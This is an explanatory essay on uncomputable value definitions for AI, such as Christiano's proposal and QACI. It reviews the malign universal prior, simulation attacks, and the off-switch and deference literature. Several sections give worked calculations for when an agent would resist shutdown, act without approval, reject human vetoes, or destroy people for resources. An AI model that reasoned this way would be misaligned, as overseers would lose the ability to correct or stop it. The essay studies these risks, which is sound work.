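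Average error is a poor way to judge a predictor when an agent will use it to search for the highest-scoring plan. Suppose one predictor adds 0.1 to the true score of each of 10,000 plans. Another is exact except that it gives one catastrophic plan a score of 1 instead of 0. The first has an average squared error of 0.01 and the second only 0.0001, so the second is a hundred times better on this measure. Yet an agent using the first predictor will always choose the best plan, while an agent using the second will choose the catastrophe if every other plan scores below 1. To penalize the second predictor properly, we have to know which mistakes are catastrophic, which is information the value definition was supposed to provide.

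Christiano answered that the AI doesn't need to commit to a prediction. It should choose the action with the highest expected score given its uncertainty about U, and he thought this captured the right notion of approximation. This rule settles how the AI should use its probabilities, but an AI that assigns 99 per cent probability to a false claim can still follow it perfectly, so we also need a standard for the probabilities themselves.

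By Kosoy's preferred standard, an estimator is good if no other efficient method could do better on average over many problems. This standard is easiest to meet when we can generate problems together with their answers. For example, nobody knows a fast way to factor large numbers on an ordinary computer, but we can multiply two large primes and get a number whose factors we already know. We can't generate people together with the verdicts they would reach in T. Kosoy noted that a good estimator exists for any function if somebody supplies enough helpful information in advance, but in general that information is as hard to compute as the function itself.

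Christiano pointed out that people can effectively pursue abstractly defined goals. Kosoy disagreed, arguing that people's intuitions about mathematical statements come from experience with formal proofs, so they can judge only statements with short proofs or refutations. Christiano accepted that an optimal estimator was almost certainly out of reach, but he thought a person could try to maximize the output of a long process of reflection "to the best of their abilities", and that this would be good enough if the person was also competent at shorter-term tasks such as gathering resources. The disagreement is partly about whether U resembles an arbitrary mathematical statement or a question about human character. Christiano's comparison with human goal pursuit works better the more U depends on familiar features of people.

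### Auditing without an answer key

An audit normally compares some of an agent's estimates with the truth. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, each answer had some chance of an audit, which replaced the reward model's score with the reference score and penalized the answer if the reward model had overrated it by too much. When the expected penalty was held constant, frequent audits with small penalties worked better than rare audits with large ones. Random audits were as effective, per audit, as audits of suspicious answers. When the threshold for triggering an audit was predictable, a small excess of answers appeared just below it, an early sign of a problem.

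Nobody could audit estimates of U in this way, but a second estimate can reveal part of the error. In the example with 1,000 actions, suppose a second estimator makes independent errors of the same size. It will give the action the agent rates highest a value of about 2.3 on average, compared with the agent's own estimate of 4.6. For actions chosen at random, the two estimators will agree on average. The difference therefore shows how much selection has inflated the agent's estimate, even though the true value of every action remains unknown.

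The agent could check its estimates by reconsidering a random sample of its decisions with ten times as much computation. If its estimates were sound, they would rise about as often and as far as they fell. If the estimates for the actions it had chosen consistently fell, it should have been more cautious.

Yang and colleagues used their stronger judge for a similar purpose, without assuming that its scores were correct. They reasoned that a constant bias in this judge would shift the whole curve, so it could not make quality appear to fall while the weaker judge's scores rose. They acknowledged that a bias that changed during training could produce the same pattern, so they also looked at the answers, which had become more like templates.

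Designers could also test the agent on small versions of the definition. They might give volunteers an ordinary computer and a week to think about a question, then compare the volunteers' conclusions with the agent's predictions. The test should include the agent's most extreme predictions, since a random sample would probably miss the mistakes that the agent's search exploits. Kosoy suggested checking inferred values on scenarios simple enough to specify formally, but warned that mistakes could still appear in more complicated scenarios. Neither test can check the verdicts that matter most, which come after far more thought than any volunteer can give.

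Comparing two estimators works only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If their errors in the example have a correlation of 0.8, the second estimator will rate the favourite action at about 4.1, and the audit will reveal less than a quarter of the real shortfall. The two reference models used by Wang and colleagues came from the same series but had different base models, and their scores correlated at 0.925. We can't tell from their agreement alone whether both were accurate or both made the same mistakes. Two estimators of U that learned about people from the same books might agree about how a thousand years in T would change someone, and both be wrong.

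## Other agents that could bend the estimate

An agent with an uncomputable goal might face errors in its estimate that somebody caused on purpose, as well as accidental ones. The danger comes from the universal prior's preference for short programs. Christiano's definition relies on such a preference to pick out H, QACI relies on one to locate files in the world, and the agent may need the prior itself to form beliefs about its surroundings. In a 2016 blog post, Christiano argued that the prior may be "malign", because other intelligent beings may control much of what it predicts and use that control for their own ends.

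### How a short program could contain an attacker

The shortest program that produces an output can do so indirectly. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, imagines a version of Python in which every character outside quotation marks has to appear ten times in a row. The language can also run quoted text as ordinary Python, so the shortest program for almost any task puts ordinary Python in quotation marks. Likewise, the shortest program that predicts what someone will type next might simulate a different universe in which somebody is simulating ours.

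Such a universe could have a very short description. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a few fixed rules. Xu guesses that 16 bytes might be enough for the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and an instruction to read one cell at regular intervals. He gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The allowance for the starting pattern is especially speculative, because nobody has found a pattern that leads to intelligent life. Evolution might take an immense number of steps, but the universal prior does not penalize running time.

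The inhabitants might discover the laws of their universe and notice how simple they are. They would then know that programs describing their universe have some weight in the universal prior, and that the output of those programs depends partly on the inhabitants' actions. For example, one program describing our universe prints a 1 for every hour in which there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon, so whoever controls the Moon controls that program's predictions.

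Inhabitants who wanted to influence other universes would look for people who use the universal prior to make important decisions. They would work out what data those people have seen and reproduce it through an output they control. They would keep predicting correctly until an important decision came up, then make a false prediction that benefited them. Checking their predictions before then would not expose them, because a program that always predicts correctly would have made the same ones.

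The attack works if the attackers' program is shorter than every honest program that fits the data. An honest program may have to describe our physics and then find a particular camera or file, which could take many bits. The attackers can choose an output that is easy to describe, and they save more bits by ignoring everyone they have no reason to influence. Xu suggests that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours the attackers, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. Concentrating on the important decisions in those universes would multiply the attackers' weight by between 10^9 and 10^12, which is worth 30 to 40 bits. If their program were 10 bits shorter than the best honest program, it would have about 99.9 per cent of the weight the two share.

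### Why the attack might fail

Xu argues that a treacherous program doesn't have to be longer than an honest one. It needs no extra instruction to turn treacherous, because it only has to describe a universe whose inhabitants think of the treachery themselves.

The attackers also can't see their own output. *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, a detailed critique of Christiano's argument, describes a machine that calculates on one set of tapes and prints to another that it never reads. Nothing on the working tapes reveals what the machine prints, and for every machine that prints a 1 under some condition, an equally simple one prints a 0 under the same condition. So the inhabitants, however intelligent, can only guess how their actions affect the output.

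Christiano agreed that the attackers would be guessing, but the same ambiguity between 0 and 1 also halves the weight of the honest program. The attackers only have to control possible outputs with more total weight than those that happen to record a particular camera on Earth. They could encode their message in the most energetic events in their universe or in star-sized clumps of matter, and could do many such things at once. He expected a civilization that tried this to have an overwhelming advantage over the camera.

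The critique also proposes an honest competitor, a program that could search possible universes for data on which important decisions depend and predict those data without any inhabitants to plan a betrayal. The critic first estimated that this program would take about 30 bits and the attack about 96, with 18 for intelligent life to appear, 18 for the output not to have started too early, 40 for the inhabitants to guess how the output works, 15 for them to decide to imitate important data, and 5 for them to plan the betrayal. By these estimates, the attackers would have only about one part in 10^20 of the honest program's weight. Christiano replied that it would be simpler to search for signals that a civilization could plant deliberately than for important decisions, which would remove much of the difference. Nobody knows how to calculate any of these numbers, and the critic's range for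 the 40-bit step alone was 18 to 150 bits.

In 2024 the blogger nostalgebraist, in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, asked how the attackers could simulate anyone using the universal prior when no program can compute it. They could simulate people who use a computable approximation, but a practical approximation would favour fast programs, and a program that spends most of its time on irrelevant galaxies is slow. The attackers could therefore influence only the exact prior, which they could not reason about well, and not the practical approximations that they could reason about. If their simulation contained a copy of themselves, it would also run behind their own time, and would reach the moment when somebody read their output only after that moment had passed.

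A commenter replied that an expert adviser can manipulate a government without building a copy of it, by guessing how officials decide whom to trust. nostalgebraist doubted the comparison because the attackers are part of the prior they are reasoning about, and a small error in such a circular problem can completely change the answer.

Part of this objection doesn't apply to value definitions. Perhaps nobody will ever use the exact universal prior to make predictions, but a designer can write a definition that refers to it exactly. Simulating the designers as they write the definition is computable, so attackers could do it and copy the brain recordings from the simulation. They would still have to guess whether their own program was the shortest one that fits the recordings.

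In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025), a sceptic, now accepts part of the argument. The universal prior does not assume that data come from somebody making predictions, so an honest program needs extra bits to point to a computer on an inhabited planet rather than, say, the inside of a star. Attackers who care only about decision-makers get most of that information without using those bits. But the attack needs a simple universe that produces intelligent life fairly quickly, has plenty of computing power, and has inhabitants who care very much about influencing other universes. If several civilizations attack, they may also need to coordinate without being able to predict one another exactly. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign "in practice". The question remains open, and *Malign Prior Arguments*, a LessWrong index last edited in February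 2026, lists posts on both sides.

### An attacker inside the definition

In Christiano's definition, the shortest program that fits the recordings might describe a universe whose inhabitants imitate the volunteer. Those inhabitants would take the volunteer's place in T and choose U. They would have no influence on H if a program that described the real volunteer were even one bit shorter. They wouldn't have to guess when to stop imitating the volunteer, since only the recorded responses have to match.

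An attack of this kind changes U itself, so the better an agent estimates U, the better it serves the attackers. Xu discusses a desperate plan, suggested by Christiano, in which people use the universal prior to construct a utility function that will control the entire future. Attackers would have a strong incentive to influence that function, so Xu expects it to represent the values of some simulated universe.

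A time limit in the search for H would help if it gave a brain model enough time to run but not a program that has to evolve a civilization first. A milder penalty on running time might achieve little. For example, the speed prior, an alternative to the universal prior, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so a run of 10^100 steps adds only about 332 bits. Xu also reports an argument by the researcher Evan Hubinger that even very fast programs may be malign. A fast way to solve a problem may be to search for another program that solves it, and the program found may have time left for other purposes.

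Another option is to measure program length in a programming language that depends on precise historical data. Attackers would then have to simulate that history before they could tell how much weight their universe has. Xu points out that this might not be difficult in some universes.

### An agent that thinks it is in a simulation

Attackers could also mislead the agent about where it is. The agent might conclude that it is probably in a simulation whose owner decides what happens next. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (Matolcsi, 2024) argues that the problem can arise without the universal prior.

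A review of Xu's post similarly argues that any sufficiently powerful agent is at risk if it prefers simple explanations and its hypotheses have to account directly for its own observations. In the review's story, wizards summon a brilliant being to save their world. The being soon understands the world's physics but wonders why it is itself and not, for example, a milkmaid. It decides that somebody is simulating the world and focusing on its point of view to influence it, so it tries to please the simulators instead of the wizards.

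For example, suppose an agent values outcomes in the world around it. In the real world, helping people scores 0.9 and obeying an imagined simulator scores 0. In a simulation, helping scores 0.5 and obeying scores 0.6, because the simulator rewards obedience. The agent will obey if it is more than 90 per cent sure that it is in a simulation, even though obeying would be disastrous if it were wrong.

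The owner of a simulation can't offer the same reward to an agent with Christiano's goal, because nobody can change the value of U. But the agent learns about H by observing people, and it might decide that the people around it are imitations designed to mislead it. Its estimate would then move away from U. Better reasoning could correct this mistake, but it could not remove an attacker from the definition of H.

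Attackers don't necessarily gain by running more simulations. Wyeth argues that a trillion simulations of an agent would not have a trillion times the weight of one. Singling out one of a trillion copies takes about 40 extra bits, which divides the weight of each copy by about a trillion. The agent also learns something each time an important moment passes without interference, but it may learn slowly. Wyeth also quotes Wei Dai's point that attackers could keep starting new simulations that include everything the agent has already observed.

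The agent could act as if it were outside any simulation, since its choices there would have larger consequences. To do so, it would need a formal way to recognize hypotheses about simulations, which is hard to specify. If the agent is still learning its values, simulation hypotheses can also affect what it learns, so it might follow the rule perfectly while pursuing values that an attacker had chosen.

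### How QACI tries to exclude attackers

In some of the universes that QACI considers, somebody has planted a copy of the question file and is ready to answer it. The observation files μ₁ and μ₂ can't rule this out, because anyone who can copy the question can copy them too.

Leake and Persson rely on a rule to exclude planted copies: for each pair of programs, f and g, only the highest-weight moments are kept. Later moments generally have less weight, so the rule should keep the original and drop a copy planted a million years later. However, the rule compares only the copies that the same f can find. If another f recognizes only the attackers' storage format, it never finds the original, and the rule selects the attackers' copy. Leake and Persson do not prove that such programs have little total weight.

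The signature on the answer is 2^31 bits long, or about 268 megabytes, so a matching string should practically never occur by chance. The hash should take too much computation for f and g to manufacture an answer that nobody gave. Leake and Persson hope to find a formal definition that can be used to check that neither these programs nor the AI is calculating the hash, but they don't yet have one. The signature doesn't prove who wrote the answer, because it uses no secret key. An intruder who reads the question on the user's computer could sign a hostile answer. If that answer appeared before the user's, the preference for earlier moments would favour it.

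An f or g that runs for long enough could itself simulate a civilization that invents an answer. The penalty for running time discourages this, but it is mild compared with the penalty for length. Under Leake and Persson's suggested measure of simplicity, a running time of 10^60 steps reduces a program's weight about as much as 100 extra bits of length, so an attack that took that long would still gain weight if it made the program more than 100 bits shorter.

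Attackers who get past these defences affect the final scores in proportion to their weight. Suppose honest answers have 90 per cent of the weight and score action A at 0.80 and action B at 0.79, while hostile answers score A at 0 and B at 1. The averages are 0.72 for A and 0.811 for B, so the AI chooses B. The harm is limited because every score lies between 0 and 1. If hostile answers have a share h of the weight, the chosen action can be worse than the best one by at most

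h / (1 − h)

on the honest scale. This is about 0.11 when h is 10 per cent, but at 50 per cent the limit is 1, which is no protection at all.

Attackers might also use a scoring function as a threat, for instance by giving high scores to whatever the honest side most wants to avoid. Leake and Persson consider replacing the average with Rose bargaining, a rule from the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor that could make such threats less effective. They call this choice tentative and do not show how well it would protect the honest answers.

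These measures concern the definition of the score, so they don't prevent the AI from believing it is in a simulation that attackers control. Leake and Persson considered having QACI return a utility function, hoping the AI would then give little weight to simulations where it couldn't change much. They weren't sure how this would work or whether it would help.

### Hostile programs in T

Even if H is an accurate model of the volunteer, the person in T could lose control of U by running a hostile program. For example, they might look for colleagues by running short programs until one produces a world that resembles Earth. Some of those programs might contain civilizations that guess what the person is looking for and imitate it. The person would then recruit colleagues who seem human but have other aims. The malign-prior argument applies here too, with a description of Earth in place of the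 brain recordings.

The person would also be at risk from AI helpers they built themselves. T has no limit on computation, so a modest program could make itself far more intelligent than the person before displaying its first message. If it deceived them, nobody outside could intervene or restart the process. One reader of the 2012 post observed that the proposal assumes the person will learn to build safe helpers before accidentally creating an unsafe one.

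With unlimited computation, the person can do some tasks without intelligent helpers. They could test a program on every input up to a certain length, or find a proof by checking every possible text in order. A proof's correctness doesn't depend on who wrote it. But if they asked T for the most convincing plan, they would get whatever convinced them best, which might be a deception. Under the definition, the person has to recognize whether it is.

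### The 2012 proposal as a trade

Another reader interpreted Christiano's proposal as an acausal trade, a bargain between parties who can't communicate but act on predictions of each other. The AI controls our world but cares only about the number T outputs, which the simulated people control. They care about our world but can't act in it. The hope is that the AI turns our world into a utopia and the people submit a high score in return.

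In earlier ideas for trading with a hostile AI, people would get at most a small share of the world it controlled. The reader thought people could get almost all of it from an AI whose designers had chosen its goal for this purpose. This AI has no use of its own for our world, so it loses nothing by giving people what they want, as long as doing so raises the score.

If the shortest program that fits the recordings contains a hostile civilization, the AI has the same reason to bargain with that civilization as with the volunteer, and would reshape our world to suit it.

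## What the agent does while it is still uncertain

An agent with an uncomputable goal has to act as soon as it is switched on, when it may know almost nothing about U, but some actions still look good to it. Suppose U favours one of two ways of arranging the world and the agent can't tell which. If it chooses now, it has an even chance of scoring 1 or 0, so its expected score is 0.5. If spending a year building computers would raise its chance of choosing correctly to 90 per cent, and the delay would reduce the score for a correct choice only from 1 to 0.98, waiting raises its expected score to about 0.88. Energy, materials and freedom from interference are useful too, because they help the agent carry out whichever arrangement it chooses.

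Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis generalizes this argument. It holds that certain intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent won't necessarily pursue such an aim just because it would help with one of its goals. The agent may also value something that the aim would damage, such as people's wellbeing, so we can't predict its behaviour without assumptions about everything it values and how much it values each thing. For an agent that doesn't know U, much depends on how likely it thinks U is to penalize its way of gathering resources.

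### The eventually-Friendly AI

In the 2012 discussion of Christiano's definition, one participant coined the term "eventually-Friendly AI" for an AI that has a correct definition of value, but one so complicated that the AI starts out with little idea of what it implies. "Friendly AI" was then the term for an AI whose goals are good for humanity. The participant expected that the less an eventually-Friendly AI knew, the more it would pursue general advantages at the expense of values it would later recognize as its own.

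The fear was that the AI would go through a destructive phase, taking the world apart for resources before learning that the world was worth keeping. If the AI never works out U, this phase might never end, and the AI could use up everything without producing anything of value. That would contradict Christiano's claim that his goal does not obviously lead to terrible consequences. One reply was that an AI based on Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition might have the same problem, if its definition is just as complicated. The participant who coined the term "destructive phase" answered that designers with some technical understanding of human values might be able to give such an AI enough guidance at launch to prevent this destruction, whereas Christiano's AI would have no guidance until it had worked out something about H's conclusions. They saw this as a reason to study ways of confining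 an AI while it is still dangerous.

Defenders of the proposal replied that the AI doesn't have to run the process in T, only reason about its likely result. A critic accepted this in principle but thought that in practice the AI might need to run it, and might consume the universe to do so. An AI that understood the definition would know that no physical computer could complete the process, but more hardware would usually improve its estimate a little, and the definition doesn't specify how accurate the estimate has to be.

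Because U can't exceed 1, an agent that expects 0.9 from its best current plan can gain at most 0.1 by thinking further. Suppose that doubling its hardware would raise its expected score by 0.04, that each further doubling would add half as much as the one before, and that the delay from each doubling would lower the score by 0.003. The agent should stop after the fourth doubling, because the fifth would add only 0.0025. But if it believes that delay doesn't lower its score, it never has a reason to stop, like the agent that can always press its button tomorrow.

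### People inside the agent's predictions

The agent could also do harm through the models it runs while thinking. To predict H's verdict, it might simulate people under stress or in isolation, and a sufficiently detailed model of a suffering person may itself suffer. H and T don't raise this concern as long as they are only defined and never run, but the agent would actually run its models. Simulating 10,000 people for a week each would create about 190 years of experience.

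An agent doesn't always need such models, since people predict their friends' reactions without simulating neurons. But detailed simulation gets easier as the agent gathers hardware, and it would be most informative about things ordinary experience doesn't cover, such as how centuries in T would change someone. An agent that suspected U would penalize simulated suffering would have a reason to avoid these simulations, but it might also have a reason to run them, to find out whether U does penalize it.

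One reader of the 2012 post worried about how to weigh simulated people against biological ones. If they count equally, the simulated people may soon be the majority, and the AI might neglect the biological people. But the reader also disliked giving simulated people less weight just because they live in a machine.

### How confident the agent must be before caution wins

Another participant in the discussion doubted that there would be a destructive phase. An AI that could work out that taking over the world would serve U could probably also realize that it should do so without destroying anything. The participant worried more that an AI starting with a realistic amount of computing power wouldn't manage to do anything at all.

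To see how much the agent would need to know, compare a fast plan, which kills everyone and turns the planet into hardware, with a careful plan, which keeps everyone alive. Let p be the agent's probability that U protects people, meaning that it gives a very low score to any future in which the agent has killed them. The careful plan scores c in either case. The fast plan scores s if U is indifferent to people and d if U protects them. The careful plan is better if

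c > (1 − p) · s + p · d, or equivalently p > (s − c) / (s − d).

With c = 0.90, s = 0.92 and d = 0, the agent needs to be only 2.2 per cent confident that U protects people to choose caution. If caution would allow a rival to take most of the resources, so that c falls to 0.5, it needs to be 46 per cent confident.

The agent would also need a higher p to justify being careful if it thought it could undo the damage. It might plan to scan everyone before killing them and restore them later, and expect that future to score 0.85 under U. With c back at 0.90, it should then be careful only if p is above 29 per cent.

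U might also reward killing people, for instance if attackers have taken H's place. Let r be the probability of this, and suppose the careful plan then scores 0 while the fast plan still scores 0.92. With the original numbers, the careful plan is better if 0.90 · (1 − r) > 0.92 · (1 − p). If r is 3 per cent, p has to be above about 5 per cent. An agent with no idea what the formula describes has no reason to think p is larger than r, so it would choose the fast plan for its slightly higher score. The participant's reply therefore works only if the agent has connected the formula with the people around it, though it doesn't need to know much about them.

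The case for caution is slightly stronger than these figures show, because an agent that keeps people alive can go on learning about U from them and can still switch to the fast plan later.

### The off-switch game

An agent could keep everyone safe and still ignore their objections. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent that is unsure of its goal would let a person stop it. In the paper's model, a robot can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to approve it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to maximize the person's utility, which only the person knows.

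Let V be the action's value to the person, with 0 as the value of switching off. The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[V · π(V)] − max{E[V], 0},

where π(V) is the probability that the person approves an action of value V. A rational person approves an action only if V is at least 0. In that case waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks V could be either positive or negative.

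*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with Rob, an AI assistant that is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Suppose Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice will approve, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking has an expected value of 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, the expected value is 40 for booking at once and 40.5 for asking first, so Rob still has a reason to ask, but only a slight one.

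Even a small risk of misunderstanding removes it. If Alice's answer fails to reflect her preference with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob should book without asking if ε is above about 1.2 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. For a robot whose beliefs about V follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they prove that waiting is best if

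σ² · E[π′(V)] > |μ| · P(correction).

Here π′(V) measures how steeply the chance of approval rises with the action's value V, and a correction is a decision that overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is more attractive when the robot is less sure and when the person's decisions track V more closely.

Like the agent pursuing U, the person at the switch doesn't know what U is. They know what they want today, which is only evidence about what H would conclude after long reflection. The agent might therefore put ε well above 1.2 per cent even for a sensible and honest person.

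More recent work has found that the argument for waiting depends on further conditions. The argument resembles a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which says that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off in expectation. But Good assumed that the agent is certain it will update its probabilities correctly. Neth points out that exact updating is computationally intractable, and that an agent with any doubt about its own updating will sometimes expect to do better by refusing free information. An agent that estimates U under logical uncertainty could hardly avoid such doubt.

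Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, model a robot that learns a person's utility from their choices. They prove that the robot always stays under supervision if the person is fully rational. If the person has limited rationality, the robot does so only if it represents its uncertainty about their utility, and even that may not be enough. They also show that people who are forced to choose between options they can't compare will look irrational to the robot, because they may choose differently the next time. This could easily happen with a choice between two good but very different futures.

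The agent may also know things that people don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI that has some code for deleting a user's files. The AI knows whether the code was written for the old or the new operating system, but only the user knows which system is running, and all four combinations are equally likely. Old code gains 3 points on the old system and loses 1 on the new one. New code gains 5 on the new system and loses 5 on the old one. If the AI always waits for approval, the best possible average is 1 point. If it runs old code immediately and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75.

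Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always defer without loss to a rational person who observes everything the AI observes, and that it never needs to defer if it observes everything the person observes. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the AI defer less.

### Fully updated deference

*The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that deference also depends on whether the agent can get the same information elsewhere, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged in 2016. In their game, the off switch is the robot's only source of information about its goal. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

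Yudkowsky calls a closely related difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose an AI thinks that three goals are equally likely to be the right one, and that people know which one is right. The AI scores 1 if it pursues the right goal and 0 otherwise, so a guess scores about 0.33 on average. If it lets people shut it down and pursue the goal themselves, they score 0.6, because they know the goal but are less capable than the AI. With only these two options, the AI accepts shutdown. But if it could stay on, watch people until it was 95 per cent sure of the goal and then pursue it, its expected score would be 0.95. Since the AI can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown before it has learned anything.

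Designers can't easily avoid this by making the goal harder to learn. The AI defers because people's behaviour reveals something about the goal, and it can learn the same information by watching them. If their behaviour reveals nothing, the AI has no reason to defer.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about people's preferences and would value their opinion on the colour, but it is not uncertain about whether to make paperclips.

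One critic thinks Yudkowsky's standard is impossible to meet. The critic argues that a rational agent that keeps receiving corrections will eventually notice if the people making them are confused, and by then it should understand human values at least as well as they do. This is reassuring if the agent is converging on the right values, but Yudkowsky was concerned that nobody knows how to specify a goal that would make it do so.

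### When there is always more to learn about U

An agent pursuing U might never finish updating, since it can't evaluate U's definition and its axioms may not determine U's value. But it may not always defer to people, because it has a reason to defer only if their decisions are evidence about what it is still uncertain of.

Suppose the agent thinks an action could score anywhere from 0.4 less to 0.6 more than shutting down, with every value equally likely. Acting then gains it 0.1 on average. If people could tell whether the action was better than shutting down, waiting for their decision would be worth 0.18. But the agent may have already learned everything they can tell it and still be uncertain about what H would think after a thousand years, which they don't know either. If they approve 80 per cent of its proposals for reasons unrelated to that question, waiting is worth only 0.8 × 0.1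 = 0.08. This is less than the 0.1 it expects from acting immediately, so the agent acts without them, however long its uncertainty lasts.

People keep thinking and changing, so they may keep producing evidence about U. The agent could use that evidence without obeying them. In Neth's hotel example with ε at 2 per cent, leaving the decision to Alice is worth about 39.7, while hearing her answer and then deciding is worth 40, because Rob will book the hotel no matter what she says.

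Deference lasts longer if people can catch mistakes that the agent can't. Suppose a plan has a 5 per cent chance of a hidden flaw. The plan scores 0 with the flaw and 0.9 without it, and shutting down scores 0.5. If people would catch the flaw 60 per cent of the time, the agent should let them veto the plan as long as they reject fewer than about 4 per cent of sound plans. If the agent puts the chance of a flaw at 1 per cent instead, it should accept their veto only if they reject fewer than about 0.8 per cent. An overconfident agent would therefore start rejecting vetoes while people could still correct it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers about this, and also show that an agent with too little confidence is of little use.

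None of this helps if the definition of U is wrong. In the off-switch game, the robot's goal is the person's utility, so the person's objections are always relevant. Here the agent's goal is U, and if it learns that H has turned selfish or that attackers control H, people's horror at the result is no longer evidence that U is low. The agent would expect people to try to switch it off and would have every reason to stop them.

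The designers would need a safeguard that doesn't depend on uncertainty about U. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a way to modify any goal, including one unrelated to human utility, so that the agent accepts changes to it. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving shutdown instructions absolute priority over everything else the agent values. Under a strict version of that rule, even a one-in-a-trillion reduction in the risk of disobeying would outweigh any gain in U, and the agent might devote all its resources to protecting its own off switch. Thorstad argues that solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance, and that existing arguments don't provide enough evidence to justify the loss.

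## Installing a mathematical definition as the goal of a real system

The arguments about deference and caution concern an agent that already pursues U. To build one, designers would need a machine that accepts an expression and tries to make the expression's value high. The proposals assume such a machine. Leake and Persson assume a program called AI that takes a scoring function and returns the best action it can find with its limited abilities. In the last step of their plan, someone carries out the action that AI(Score) returns.

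In an ordinary chess program, the goal input is the code that scores positions, and the rest of the code searches for moves that lead to high scores. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score, the same search looks for ways to lose. This works because the program can calculate the score of every position it considers. A planner that called U in the same way would never get its first result, because U is uncomputable.

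The function in Leake and Persson's notation also differs from any program that could stand in for it. A mathematical function can take another function as input regardless of how that function is described, but a physical program has to read a description, and two descriptions of the same scores might lead it to different actions, as when a hash replaces the brain recordings in Christiano's definition. The designers would therefore have to choose a wording that makes the important facts easy to find. To help with this, Leake and Persson suggest that the computer could fetch parts of the observation files from the internet when the AI looks them up, so the AI could consult a large part of the world as if it were one fixed file.

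Even after we find the right function in an AI's model of the world, we still have to make the AI care about it. One commenter on alignment proposals calls this the "motivation problem".

### Orthogonal's plan

*Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* (Leake, posting as carado, 2023) divides the work into writing a formal goal and building an AI to pursue it. The goal should lead to good worlds when pursued, and Orthogonal's best candidate was QACI. The AI should take a formal goal as input and return actions that pursue it in the kinds of world we probably live in. Leake's test for a goal was whether an oracle with unlimited computing power would take desirable actions if given that goal. If a goal passed this test, the real AI would only have to reason well enough to take satisfactory actions.

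Leake did not want to start from current models, because the idea of a goal barely applies to them. Developers might try to direct a model towards one of its own concepts, such as its concept of a happy person, but that concept could change or stop making sense as the model learns or redesigns itself. Leake wanted a goal that, once right, would stay right. Current models could still help with the research, and Orthogonal might later ask the large AI companies to join. Leake expected the plan to fail in most futures, perhaps more than nine out of ten, but thought it would succeed in most of those in which humanity survives.

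In *what i mean by alignment is in large part about making*, Nate Soares predicts that the first minds people build will be a "spaghetti-code mess" with no separate "goal slot" for a designer to fill. He thinks that making a slot that stays stable while the mind reflects on itself would require an understanding of minds that people are unlikely to gain just by trying to build one. He expects a mature superintelligence to settle on a particular goal, but by then it would not let anyone change it. If he is right, Leake had good reason to want a new design, but a finished definition of value would still leave a large part of the problem unsolved.

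Leake proposed simplifying the machine by having it act only once. The action could be to launch a second AI, which the first had designed to keep the same goal and withstand errors. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* adds that the action could be a request to run the same AI again with different inputs. The person in QACI's interval could also choose the decision theory, so the designers wouldn't have to settle it beforehand. But the first AI would still need a way to guess which action scores well, and any mistake in that guess could pass to its successor.

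Leake argued that an AI above some threshold of alignment would want to prevent bad outcomes, shutting itself down if necessary, and that above some threshold of intelligence it would succeed. Leake also claimed that people can build an AI that passes both thresholds before it does large-scale, irreversible damage. Supporting that last claim would require a design for the AI, which the plan doesn't provide.

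### What readers objected to

One reader wanted to see the method work on something easier first, such as making an AI produce diamonds. They thought a robust plan should let developers increase an AI's abilities gradually and solve easy problems before hard ones. The reply was that diamonds are harder, because someone has to define them in terms of physics, whereas QACI only has to locate data connected with a person. Orthogonal had also changed QACI to score actions instead of worlds, so that a weaker AI could do something modest but useful, such as write advice for people to read. However, that change doesn't provide a way to make the AI attempt such a task.

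Another reader doubted that mathematics could capture morality, saying that their own moral judgment relied on recognizing fuzzy features that no simple formula could compress. QACI's formula refers to a person who can already recognize such features, so it doesn't try to compress them. The objection is stronger against the machine, which would need a similar ability in order to predict the person's answers.

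A third critic did not believe that capable systems have to be strong agents with one coherent goal. The critic thought that alignment would require continual correction as people's and AIs' views of the world changed, and that no single goal could make this unnecessary. Leake's plan depends on the opposite assumption, because the AI is supposed to improve itself without supervision after launch.

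*The formal goal is a pointer*, an April 2024 defence of QACI, responds to people who dismiss the plan because nobody can compute the goal. It argues that a sufficiently advanced AI will learn what people value whether or not it is aligned, so designers only have to give it a utility function that points to those values. If QACI works, the argument goes, the AI will soon realise that the function mostly reduces to human values and will pursue them without simulating anything. One reader compared the goal to the phrase "the contents of the box in front of me", which refers to something the speaker may know nothing about.

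This answers the complaint about computation well, but it assumes an AI that already takes a utility function and maximizes it. A commenter observed that QACI research is about finding a safe goal and doesn't cover how to make an AI pursue that goal robustly. The commenter added that an AI able to guess correctly about simulated universes could probably also design dangerous nanotechnology, so building it would itself be risky.

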